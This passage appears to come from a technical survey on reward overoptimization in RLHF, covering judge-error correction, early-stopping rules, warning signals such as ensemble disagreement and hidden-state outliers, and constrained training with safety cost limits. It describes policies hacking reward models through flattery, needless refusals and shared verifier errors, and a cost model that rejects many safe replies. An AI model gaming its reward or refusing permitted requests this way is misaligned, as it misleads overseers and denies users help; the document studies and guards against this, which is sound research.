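Var(judge's score)/n + Var(judge's error)/m

The first term is easy to shrink by having the judge score more responses. The second depends on the number of human labels and on how much the judge's errors vary.

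In the following invented example, the judge marks 2,000 responses per checkpoint as acceptable or not, and people label another 200. The judge becomes more lenient as training goes on, because the policy is learning to write answers that sound right.

| Training score | Judge: acceptable | Judge's average error | Corrected | Corrected with first and last labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 52% | +2 | 50% | 50% |
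| 0.5 | 60% | +3 | 57% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 67% | +5 | **62%** | **57%** |
| 1.5 | 71% | +10 | 61% | **57%** |
| 2.0 | **73%** | +17 | 56% | 55% |
| 2.5 | 72% | +22 | 50% | 50% |

The judge's curve peaks at a training score of 2.0 and the corrected curve at 1.0. A developer who trusted the judge would set the threshold at 2.0 and get 56% acceptable responses instead of 62%. Labelling only the starting policy would not help, because subtracting the same 2 points from every row leaves the peak at 2.0.

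In the last column, the judge's error is assumed to have grown steadily between the first and last checkpoints. This puts the peak between 1.0 and 1.5, much closer to the true peak, using a third of the labels. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and this is one way to use those measurements. They cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so large changes in error are realistic.

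How many labels the judge saves depends on how often it disagrees with people. Suppose that at a training score of 1.0 it wrongly accepts 7.5% of responses and wrongly rejects 2.5%. The corrected average then has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for the 200 human labels alone. Reaching 2.4 points without a judge would take about 390 labels. Kohli cites a proof that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can do more than halve the number of labels needed, so this saving is close to the limit for such a judge.

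The corrected curve is therefore still noisy. If the judge wrongly accepts 19% of responses and wrongly rejects 2% at a training score of 2.0, the 6-point difference between that checkpoint and the one at 1.0 has a standard error of 4 points, so the corrected values would rank the two correctly about 93% of the time. Detecting a 1-point difference, such as 62% versus 61%, would take far more labels.

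A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the weight is near 1 for an accurate judge and near 0 for a useless one. With enough data, this makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. With very few labels, the basic method can do worse than ignoring the judge, so the paper's software reports no result with fewer than 15 labelled items. Locating a peak takes many more labels. Even a sample of 200 labelled responses has a 13% chance of containing no example of a fault that affects 1% of responses.

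### How often to measure

The only direct study of measurement frequency, *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), simulates a computing cluster that runs many training jobs. Its scheduler stops a job after two consecutive falls in an outside evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose until the end.

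With an evaluation after every 15% of training, 98% of the RLHF runs that the rule stopped were really overoptimizing, and it caught 99% of those that were. Measuring more often saved more computation:

| Evaluation interval (share of training) | Planned computation saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

If quality peaks 60% of the way through a run, a scheduler that measures every 5% detects the second fall at 70%. One that measures every 15% detects it at 90%, and one that measures every 30% detects only one fall before the run ends.

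In a simulation where quality fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak, raising the standard deviation of the evaluation noise from 0.01 to 0.12 cut the share of stops that were correct from 100% to 81%. The share of overoptimizing runs that the rule caught fell from 100% to 70%.

These results probably overstate how well the rule works, because quality either rose throughout or clearly fell in every simulated RLHF run. Real curves often level off, and on a plateau any three successive measurements with independent noise have a one in six chance of falling twice in a row. Over ten measurements, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 77%. Measuring more often with fewer responses each time would make false alarms more frequent.

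If the rule were applied to the HealthBench scores of Mahmoud and colleagues, measured every 50 steps, it would have stopped the weak verifier's run at step 300 and kept the checkpoint from step 200. It would not have stopped the strong verifier's run, or the weak verifier's science run, where the panel's score was almost flat.

Stopping early also makes a threshold harder to measure, since a fitted peak is more precise when the data include a clear decline. A developer who wants a proxy point can let the run continue, save checkpoints often and score only every fourth or fifth one at first. Once it is clear roughly where the peak is, the judge can score the saved checkpoints around it, and human raters can label those and a few checkpoints well before and after the peak.

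## Warning signs that need no labels

A developer can compute some warning signs at every checkpoint using only the policy and the reward models, without new labels from human raters or held-out judges.

Most of these signals indicate when to stop a run, not the score at which to hold each component. With a single reward model, the average score at the step where the signal turned can serve as the threshold. With several reward models, one signal gives the same step for all of them, but their proxy points may lie at different steps, as in the first section's invented run.

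### The self-internalization gap

In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the verifier saw the rubric during training but the policy didn't. Their self-internalization gap measures how much the policy's writing would change if it did see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric's criteria in the policy's system prompt and draw 10 responses to each of 300 test prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token of each response under the same policy, once with the rubric in the prompt (ℓ_rubric) and once without it (ℓ_plain).
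3. Average the difference over all the responses:

Δ = average of (ℓ_plain − ℓ_rubric)

Δ is normally negative because the policy generated these responses with the rubric in its context. A value of −0.30 means that each token is typically 1.35 times as likely with the rubric as without it, and a value of zero means that the rubric makes no difference.

The gap Δ should track learning because the policy can already meet most of the criteria when it sees them. Throughout training under the weak verifier, the panel of held-out judges scored medical responses written with the rubric between 75% and 83%, and those written without it no higher than 38%. So the responses written with the rubric are a good and stable target, and Δ rises as the policy learns to write similar responses without seeing the rubric. Exploiting the verifier's mistakes need not bring the policy closer to this target, so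 Δ can stall while the training score keeps climbing.

Within each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both curves rise steeply early in training. Even a curve that never turns down, 1 − e^(−step/100), correlates at 0.98 with the panel's medical scores in the previous section's table.

The positions of the peaks are more informative. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. Under the strong verifier, both peaked near the end of training, so any signal that kept rising would have done as well. The weak verifier's medical runs, which Mahmoud and colleagues repeated with larger policies, are a better test:

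| Policy size (parameters) | Δ peaks at step | Panel's score peaks at step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 250 | 250 (almost tied with 350) |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 325 | 400 |

Stopping where Δ peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, while stopping where the training score peaked would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. But always stopping at step 300 would also have been within 100 steps of the panel's peak in all three runs. In the largest policy's run, Δ began to fall before the last checkpoint, at step 400, and the panel's score had not declined by then.

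Longer responses don't explain the pattern. In medicine, response length grew 4.1-fold under the weak verifier and 2.8-fold under the strong one, but Δ stalled only under the weak verifier.

The gap can't reveal flaws in the rubric itself. Under the strong verifier, Δ kept improving until the last checkpoint. Yet judges who didn't use the rubric rated the final policy below the starting model in all four main runs, by 0.31 to 2.26 points on a seven-point scale.

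### Tokens outside the reward model's training data

Dai and colleagues detect text unlike their reward model's training data by giving the model a second output that predicts the next token in its training responses. They call a token unsupported if its predicted probability is below a cut-off, 1 in 10,000 by default. One such token makes the whole response unsupported.

They collected the responses from three PPO runs with different random seeds and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. They then checked how often the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response:

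| Run | Agreement when all tokens were supported | Agreement otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The first run, which the paper's main text reports, shows the largest difference, but the difference is in the same direction in all three runs. The number of unsupported tokens per response also rose sharply as overoptimization set in. Dai and colleagues did not test this count as a stopping rule.

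The agreement figures pool responses from each entire run. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also changed in other ways, so the unsupported tokens may not be what made the scores unreliable. They could still be a useful warning, but longer responses are more likely to contain at least one. If 0.2% of tokens are unsupported, a 200-token response has a 33% chance of containing one or more, and a 500-token response has a 63% chance. PPO's responses grew almost to the maximum length in these experiments. Tracking the share of tokens that are unsupported would avoid alarms caused only by longer responses.

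The signal is also likely to miss faults that involve only ordinary words, such as flattery, needless refusals and irrelevant true facts, all of which can raise a reward model's score.

### Disagreement among reward models

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons should give similar scores to familiar responses and may diverge on unfamiliar ones. Coste and colleagues measured the variance among the scores of their five proxies. When PPO maximized the average of the five scores, the variance grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with 25% of the labels reversed. With the noisy labels, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the reward limited this growth to about 20%. The penalty also reduced overoptimization, which suggests that the variance is informative. But they used the variance only as a penalty and never tested whether a rise in it marks the gold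 score's peak.

The main weakness of these warning signs is that the reward models can all make the same mistake. Suppose three of them score a response at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. Its true quality could be 3, or it could be 1 with all three overrating it by about 2. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. So no calculation that uses only the scores can detect a shared error.

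They also show what disagreement does measure. Suppose each of J reward models has an error made up of a shared part and an independent individual part. Then

expected disagreement = Var(individual) × (J − 1)/J

error variance of the average score = Var(shared) + Var(individual)/J

Here are two invented ensembles of five reward models:

| Var(shared) | Var(individual) | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
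|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The second ensemble's members disagree a tenth as much as the first's, but the error variance of their average score is 4.6 times as large. Wide disagreement can be harmless because individual errors partly cancel in the average, and a serious fault can be present even when the members mostly agree.

Shared errors are common in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles were more robust when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but policies could still exploit errors that all the members made. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined verdicts of several models kept gaining reward while its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, declined. *Theoretical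 Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that if an ensemble's members share a systematic bias, adding more members brings the policy closer to the one favoured by that bias.

In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, by a version of the previous section's formula for effective votes. This may understate their independence, because the audit measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared by all four. As a remedy, Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the scores with two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated, but this requires the kind of evidence that disagreement between reward models was supposed to replace.

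### Outliers in hidden states

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a vector of numbers. It is trained to keep information that predicts preferences and discard the rest. They found that responses exploiting the reward model lie far from the starting policy's responses in this compressed space.

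For a response with vector s, they calculate

d² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)

where m is the average vector of the starting policy's responses and Σ is their covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance makes a given shift count for more in directions where the starting responses vary little. If the starting vectors are normally distributed, d² follows a known distribution, chi-squared, with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has dimensions. A response is an outlier if a value as large as its d² would occur less than 1% of the time. With two dimensions, that means a d² above 9.21. The warning signal, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), is the share of the trained policy's responses that are outliers.

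Miao and colleagues compared the outliers with responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward, based on a list of known faults such as excessive caution, repetition and failure to address the question. They also tracked GPT-4's win rates for the trained policy against the starting model. With standard reward models, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and win rates fell markedly in the later stages. Both checks relied on GPT-4's judgment, and people rated none of these responses. Because GPT-4 was looking for particular faults, the comparison is weaker evidence about faults that weren't on its list.

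The outliers appeared only in InfoRM's compressed space, not in the hidden states of standard reward models, so a developer who trains a policy against a standard reward model would also have to train an InfoRM to monitor it. *InfoRM* (2024) had proposed an earlier index of this kind, based on how far clusters of the trained policy's responses lie from the starting policy's nearest response. Both measures detect distance from the starting policy, so a policy that improved in an unfamiliar way could also trigger them.

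The policy's hidden states also contain information about preferences. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that these states were more similar for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels, especially in the model's deeper layers. The researchers use the states to update the reward model throughout training, not to detect a turning point. The updates treat the reward model's highest-scoring response as better than its lowest-scoring one, so they could reinforce a systematic error in its ranking.

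### A separate signal for each component

None of these studies computed a separate signal for each component while training on several reward models. All four signals could be adapted, with different requirements:

| Signal | What each component would need | Evidence beyond the first runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-internalization gap | Written criteria | Two larger policies, with the same medical prompts and verifier |
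| Unsupported tokens | Its own set of training responses | Two more seeds of the same experiment |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several copies of its reward model | None as a stopping signal |
| Hidden-state outliers | Its own InfoRM | Four language models and 15 datasets |

A developer could measure the self-internalization gap for safety alone by putting only the safety criteria in the system prompt, and could do the same for factuality. This would not work for a reward model trained on comparisons without written criteria.

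Unsupported tokens would distinguish between components only if their reward models learned from different responses. If labellers rated the same responses for both helpfulness and safety, the two next-token predictors would be nearly identical. Disagreement could still differ between the two components, because the labels differ. Dai and colleagues leave the extension to several reward models to future work.

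Miao and colleagues come closest to separating components. They trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but reported results separately for each kind of prompt. With InfoRM as the training reward, the late decline in win rate disappeared on helpfulness prompts but partly remained on harmlessness prompts. These results show which kind of prompt the policy was getting worse on, but not the score at which to hold a separate safety component.

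The hidden-state results also have the broadest support. The 2024 paper had already reported the outliers, so the later experiments were partly a fresh test of that pattern, although MOP itself was new. The additional runs for the other signals mostly repeat the original set-up, so they provide little evidence about other reward models or tasks.

Only the self-internalization gap has a peak of its own. The other three signals rise during overoptimization, so the developer has to decide what level counts as an alarm. They could run one sweep with a held-out judge or human raters, note the signal's level where quality peaks, and use that level in later runs. They would have to recalibrate for each new reward model. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, for example, disagreement started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, so an alarm calibrated on clean labels could have gone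 off before training began.

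## What happens when the thresholds are set wrong

Every method for locating a proxy point leaves some error. Moskovitz and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by training policies with equality constraints at the thresholds from their fitted surface, and at values 10% lower and 10% higher, with five random seeds for each setting.

With low thresholds, the evaluation score improved faster at first, because the policy met its targets sooner and could start reducing its KL divergence. The score then levelled off below what the original thresholds achieved. With high thresholds, training kept pushing both component scores up regardless of the KL divergence, which also gave worse results. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it is uncertain how much worse each setting did.

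### How large an error of 10% is

Ten per cent sounds small, but it is a large part of the range that the scores covered when Moskovitz and colleagues trained on one component at a time:

| | METEOR | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the surface | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 10% lower | 0.207 | 0.432 |
| 10% higher | 0.253 | 0.528 |
| Range in the single-reward runs | about 0.18 to 0.23 | about 0.44 to 0.50 |
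| 10% of the threshold, as a share of that range | 46% | 80% |

Each raised threshold is higher than the average score that policies reached when they trained on that component alone, with no KL penalty, so the thresholds were probably out of reach, at least together. The high setting therefore shows what happens when the thresholds hardly limit training, but it is little evidence about thresholds set slightly too high. The researchers also moved both thresholds in the same direction, so the test doesn't show which one mattered more.

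For a learned reward model, an error of 10% has no meaning, because the scores have no fixed zero. In the earlier example of a reward model and its retrained copy, the original has a starting average of 2.0 and a proxy point of 3.5, so a threshold 10% too high is 3.85 and overshoots by 23% of the rise from the starting score. On the copy, where these scores are −1.0 and 0.5, a threshold 10% too high is 0.55, an overshoot of only 3% of the rise. A better unit is the distance from the starting score:

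error = (θ − θ*) / (θ* − s₀)

Here θ is the threshold, θ* is the proxy point, and s₀ is the starting policy's average score. Shifting or rescaling the scores leaves this number unchanged.

### At least, at most or exactly

Moskovitz and colleagues also compared three types of constraint, all with the same thresholds:

| Constraint | What training maximizes | Component scores | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|
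| At least θ | Negative KL divergence | Intent kept rising past its threshold | Nearly as good as "exactly" |
| At most θ | Weighted sum of METEOR and intent | Stayed below the thresholds | Worse than the other two |
| Exactly θ | Negative KL divergence | Close to both thresholds | Slightly the best at the end |

They suggest that "at least" finished slightly behind "exactly" because the intent score drifted, and they attribute the poor result of "at most" to unstable training.

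The comparison doesn't isolate the type of constraint, because the "at most" runs also had a different objective. If the policy only had to minimize KL divergence while staying under two caps, it could have remained the starting policy. To push the scores up, the objective included the same two rewards that were constrained.

When the researchers trained for 384,000 steps instead of 128,000, with three seeds, the constrained policies in the "exactly" runs were also more stable than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The fixed weights were the best of ten settings, but the researchers had chosen them for the shorter run.

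Another of their methods used fixed weights to penalize the squared distance from each threshold. As the paper writes the formula, the penalty applies to each reply's reward and not to the policy's average. An intent score is always 0 or 1, and its threshold is 0.48, so a reply that matches the reference's category has a penalty of (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27, and one that doesn't match has a penalty of (0 − 0.48)² = 0.23. Taken literally, the formula penalizes replies of the wrong type slightly less, because it uses a threshold on an average as a target for individual replies.

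### Oscillation

The policy and the multiplier respond to each other with a delay. The multiplier peaks just as the score reaches its threshold, so the score overshoots before the multiplier falls.

In a small invented example, the score swings around its threshold by growing amounts. Let x be the score minus its threshold, and let m be the multiplier minus the value that would hold the score steady. In each round, x changes by m/2 and m changes by −x/2. Starting from a shortfall of 1 with m = 0, the score overshoots by 1.19 after five rounds and by 2.17 after seven. Smaller steps slow this growth but never stop it. If the objective also pulls the score back, removing half of x each round, the swings shrink by about 13% per round.

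A KL objective can provide this kind of pull, because each further rise in the score requires a larger increase in divergence than the last. This may partly explain why the runs that minimized KL divergence were more stable than the "at most" runs. In theory, the average of the policies and multipliers over all of training converges to the solution, under conditions that language models don't strictly meet. The last policy, which is usually the one a developer wants to use, may not be close to the solution.

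Moskovitz and colleagues note that the problem is worst for thresholds in the middle of a reward's range. If a threshold is very high or very low, the multiplier can stay near one end of its range, but an intermediate threshold requires a balance. This affects proxy points, which usually lie between the starting score and the highest score that training can reach. Averaging over seeds can hide the swings, since one run may be above the threshold while another is below it.

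The researchers found that using little momentum (0.1) to update the multipliers helped, because with more momentum a multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraint. It also helped to measure violations from the rewards the policy received instead of from the learned value estimates, which were inaccurate early in training. A developer can also save checkpoints and choose one whose scores are all close to their thresholds, instead of taking the last.

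### Thresholds that no policy can meet together

If the thresholds conflict, the multipliers keep rising until they reach their limit. In Moskovitz and colleagues' method, the weights on the component rewards and on the KL term add up to N, the number of components:

weight on the KL term = N − Σ σ(μᵢ)

Here σ(μᵢ) is the squashed multiplier for component i. If there are two components and both stay below their thresholds, their weights approach 1 and the weight on the KL term approaches zero. The policy then maximizes the unweighted sum of the two scores, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. That sum is a fixed composite reward, which constrained training was supposed to replace.

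Such pairs also wasted training in the single-run search. A multiplier that stays at its limit while its score has stopped rising is a sign that the threshold is too high, either alone or combined with the others.

### What the multiplier measures

A component's multiplier measures how much its threshold limits the objective that training optimizes, so it doesn't fully measure how much the threshold matters.

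Take one component with an equality constraint, and let D(θ) be the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can average θ. The Lagrangian is

L = −KL + μ(v − θ)

At the solution v equals θ, so L equals −D(θ). If θ rises slightly, L changes directly by −μ per unit. It also changes indirectly, because the best policy and multiplier both shift, but L is flat in both of them at the solution, so this indirect effect is zero to first order. Therefore

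dD/dθ = μ

The multiplier is the rate at which KL divergence changes with the threshold, in nats per point of score. Economists call this a shadow price.

Suppose the starting policy's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among policies with an average score of μ, the one that diverges least from the starting policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(μ·score), up to a constant. Its divergence is μ²/2 nats, so a threshold of θ has a multiplier of θ and requires a divergence of θ²/2 nats. The table compares these values with the loss in true quality for two invented quality curves that both peak at a score of 1.9. On the smooth curve, the loss is (θ − 1.9)². On the curve with a sharp peak, the loss is 1 point of quality for each point of score below the peak and 4 points for each point above it.

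| Threshold | Least KL (nats) | Multiplier | Quality lost, smooth peak | Quality lost, sharp peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 1.7 | 1.45 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.81 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 2.21 | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 2.3 | 2.65 | 2.3 | 0.16 | 1.60 |

The multiplier rises steadily through the peak, so it doesn't show where the peak is. At the smooth peak, moving the threshold slightly reduces quality very little, even though the multiplier is 1.9 nats per point. Halving a small error there cuts the quality loss to a quarter, as near the peak of the best-of-n curve. Past the sharp peak, the loss is proportional to the error and much larger. A sharp drop is plausible when the policy suddenly finds an exploit, such as a refusal that a safety reward always scores highly.

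If overshooting causes a larger loss than undershooting, the threshold should be lower than the best estimate of the proxy point. Let a be the loss per point below the peak and b the loss per point above it. The threshold that minimizes expected loss has a probability of a/(a + b) of being above the true proxy point. For the sharp peak, this is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the estimate is 1.9 with a normally distributed error of 0.15, the best threshold is about 1.77.

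The same reasoning applies when the objective is a helpfulness score and the constraint limits harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and selects among its responses by r − λc. They derive how the average cost responds to the multiplier λ under the best KL-penalized policy:

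d(average cost)/dλ = −Var(c)/β

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, and the variance is an average over prompts. A variance can't be negative, so the average cost never rises with λ, and a binary search can find the λ at which the cost equals the limit. For Llama-3.2-3B, that λ was 0.6. In theory, relaxing the limit by 0.1 would gain about 0.06 points of helpfulness, net of the KL penalty.

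In their best-of-n tests, a smaller λ broke the cost limit, while a larger one met it but reduced helpfulness. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness stayed roughly the same whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the judge merges the two qualities into one, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for an outside pair of reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the outside models are also learned and may share errors with the ones that selected the responses. Without human ratings, we can't tell from this experiment how much a wrong λ would reduce quality.

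### A steady score with changing quality

The most serious objection to thresholds comes from Dai and colleagues, who rebuilt the "exactly" method with a learned reward model in place of METEOR and intent. They tested reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters against an 8-billion-parameter gold model, and set the threshold at the most conservative proxy point from several earlier runs. The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to set a threshold for when overoptimization begins.

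Training was also unstable, and constrained PPO had the most erratic response lengths of the methods they compared. They had clipped the multiplier at −1 and 1 instead of squashing it smoothly, because with smooth squashing it adjusted too slowly in their short runs. Some of the instability may come from this change, or from tuning constrained PPO less than their own method. But the experiment had only one constraint, so conflicting thresholds or a badly fitted surface can't explain the result.

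Many policies can share one average score. In this invented case, a single prompt has three possible responses:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| True quality | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A policy that always gives response B has an average score of 1 and an average quality of 3. A policy that alternates between A and C has the same average score but an average quality of 0.5. A constraint on the average score can't distinguish between the two policies.

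In theory, training should choose the policy that meets the equality constraint with the least KL divergence. With one component, this is also the best policy for ordinary KL-penalized training at some penalty strength. If training had converged to it, the gold score would have stopped changing. The gold score kept changing, which suggests that training was still moving among policies with similar average scores. Some of this movement can be good, since a policy that has just reached its threshold may still be reducing unnecessary divergence.

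The average can also hide prompts that overshoot. Suppose quality on each prompt is 3x − x², where x is the prompt's score, so quality peaks at x = 1.5. If every prompt has a score of 1.5, average quality is 2.25. If half the prompts have a score of 0.5 and the other half 2.5, the average score is still 1.5, but average quality is 1.25. With this curve, average quality equals the quality at the average score minus the variance of the scores across prompts. A policy can therefore get worse while its average score stays constant, because its scores spread out.

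In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed that safe responses can offset unsafe ones in an average safety cost, which they called safety compensation. In their cost model, a response is safe if its cost is zero or less. Two responses with costs of −10 and +5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They started one experiment from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average didn't make the model safer because it already met that limit.

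Their remedy is to penalize λ times the average of max(cost, 0), so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. This reduced the number of unsafe responses because zero is supposed to separate safe from unsafe for every response. A proxy point doesn't mark such a boundary for each response, so a developer would have to measure where quality starts to fall on individual prompts before applying the same formula to a helpfulness threshold.

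A different approach considers the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, rank the trained policy's costs and the starting policy's costs from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank. The total improvement has to reach a set amount κ:

∫₀¹ max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_trained(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost that a share q of the policy's responses don't exceed. In the reported results, more responses were harmless than with a limit on the average cost, including on a separate safety test, and helpfulness stayed competitive. But the formula counts only decreases in cost. If the costs at the lower 90% of ranks fall by 1 and those at the top 10% rise by 5, the left side of the formula is still 0.9. The method can give the highest costs more weight, but a rise in those costs still counts as zero.

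### Possible replies

One reply to Dai and colleagues is to add a limit on the KL divergence, which would rule out policies that hold the right average score by writing very unusual text. However, a limit strict enough to prevent overoptimization may also exclude better policies. Dai and colleagues tested KL penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score rose consistently only near the starting policy. Their own method, which discourages tokens that were unlikely in the reward model's training data, kept improving the gold score at larger divergences.

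The KL divergence is still a useful diagnostic. Each threshold has a smallest possible divergence, so if the divergence rises while the score stays constant, the policy is moving away from the solution. The developer can also track how scores vary across prompts, or set separate thresholds for different types of prompt.

Another reply is to re-estimate the proxy point during constrained training. A held-out judge or human raters would score the policy at intervals, and the developer would lower the threshold if quality fell while the score stayed near its target. The advantage is that these measurements come from the policies the threshold is supposed to control, whereas Dai and colleagues took theirs from runs without a KL penalty. However, the developer has to pay for new ratings, and if quality changes because training is moving between policies with the same score, no single threshold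 will fix it.

The objection needs more testing. It relies on a gold model, and Dai and colleagues left constrained PPO out of their only comparison that used GPT-4o as a stand-in for human judgment. In that comparison, ordinary PPO's Elo rating fell from 1,182 at step 79 to 1,164 at step 158, while their method's rose from 1,225 to 1,254.

### Margins on safety limits

A developer who doubts a limit can add a margin to it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, compare this with Safe RLHF, a method that maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. Their version, HC-RLHF, works in two stages:

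1. Train with a stricter constraint: average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, where τ is the limit.
2. Measure the policy's costs on prompts set aside for this purpose and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average. If the bound exceeds τ, return no policy.

The factor K depends on the allowed failure rate δ, the batch size B and the number n of prompts set aside:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

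Each t is a cut-off from Student's t distribution, about 1.3 for a failure rate of 10%. With an invented standard deviation of 5, batches of 64 and 4,000 prompts set aside, the margin is about 3.4 points of cost. Nearly all of this comes from the batch size, so it mostly reflects the noise in each training step.

They varied the limit for Llama-3.2-3B and checked whether the average cost on a large held-out dataset met it:

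| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

This was a single trial. Missing the limit doesn't mean the policy was harmful, since a policy that misses a limit of −9 may have a lower average cost than one that meets a limit of 0. In a separate test with a smaller model and a limit of 0, HC-RLHF had no failures in 30 trials. That is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the 10% the method is designed to allow.

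The margin did not visibly reduce helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. It rated HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. Chittepu and colleagues don't report how helpfulness changed across the five limits, so it is unknown how much helpfulness is lost when a limit is far too strict.

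A stricter limit can even raise the helpfulness score. Differentiating the average reward in the LARA model in the same way as the average cost gives

d(average helpfulness)/dλ = −Cov(r, c)/β

If the more helpful responses also tend to be less harmful, the covariance is negative and helpfulness rises with λ. The policy pays for this with a larger KL divergence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports results that fit this case:

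| Method | Helpfulness score | Average cost | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 2.78 | −0.57 | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.05 | −2.97 | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| The paper's own method | 4.22 | −3.03 | 80.7% | 82.1% |

The policy trained only for helpfulness also beat the starting model on harmlessness, and both methods with a cost constraint scored higher on helpfulness than that policy did. In the LARA experiments, however, helpfulness fell as λ rose, so the result depends on the data and the reward models. It probably also depends on how strict the limit already is, since a policy that refuses more and more requests must eventually become less helpful.

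### When the zero is in the wrong place

A confidence margin covers sampling error in the average cost, but not errors in the cost model. HC-RLHF's cost model learned only from comparisons, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. A policy can therefore meet the cost limit with high confidence and still be unsafe in people's judgment.

Safe RLHF tries to make zero cost the boundary between safe and unsafe responses by training the cost model on safety labels as well as comparisons. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, or ten against five when k = 5. A safe response can therefore get a positive cost, which counts as unsafe, just because the other responses were safer.

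They scored 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy with its own cost model, which accepted only 94 as safe. A second cost model that they trained on safety labels alone accepted 786, and human experts confirmed 714 of those. The original model therefore rejected at least 628 safe responses. For example, it gave a cost of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith. Many of the test prompts contained alarming words or attempts to trick the model, so the error may be smaller on ordinary requests. Still, a limit of zero on this cost model would require far more caution than its developers intended, and no confidence margin would reveal the mistake.

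Pandit and colleagues also replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit d:

maximize average helpfulness − λ · max(0, average cost − d)

They state that the violation is at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward magnitude. If rewards can be negative, the argument guarantees only a bound of 2ε, because two policies' average rewards can differ by as much as 2R. When the constrained problem has a shadow price, any fixed λ above that price removes the violation entirely at the optimum. A fixed λ avoids the delayed response of a changing multiplier, though training may still jump back and forth across the limit as the penalty switches on and off.

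In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the resulting policy had a win rate against Safe RLHF's of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. The researchers changed both the cost model and the penalty, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting the zero.
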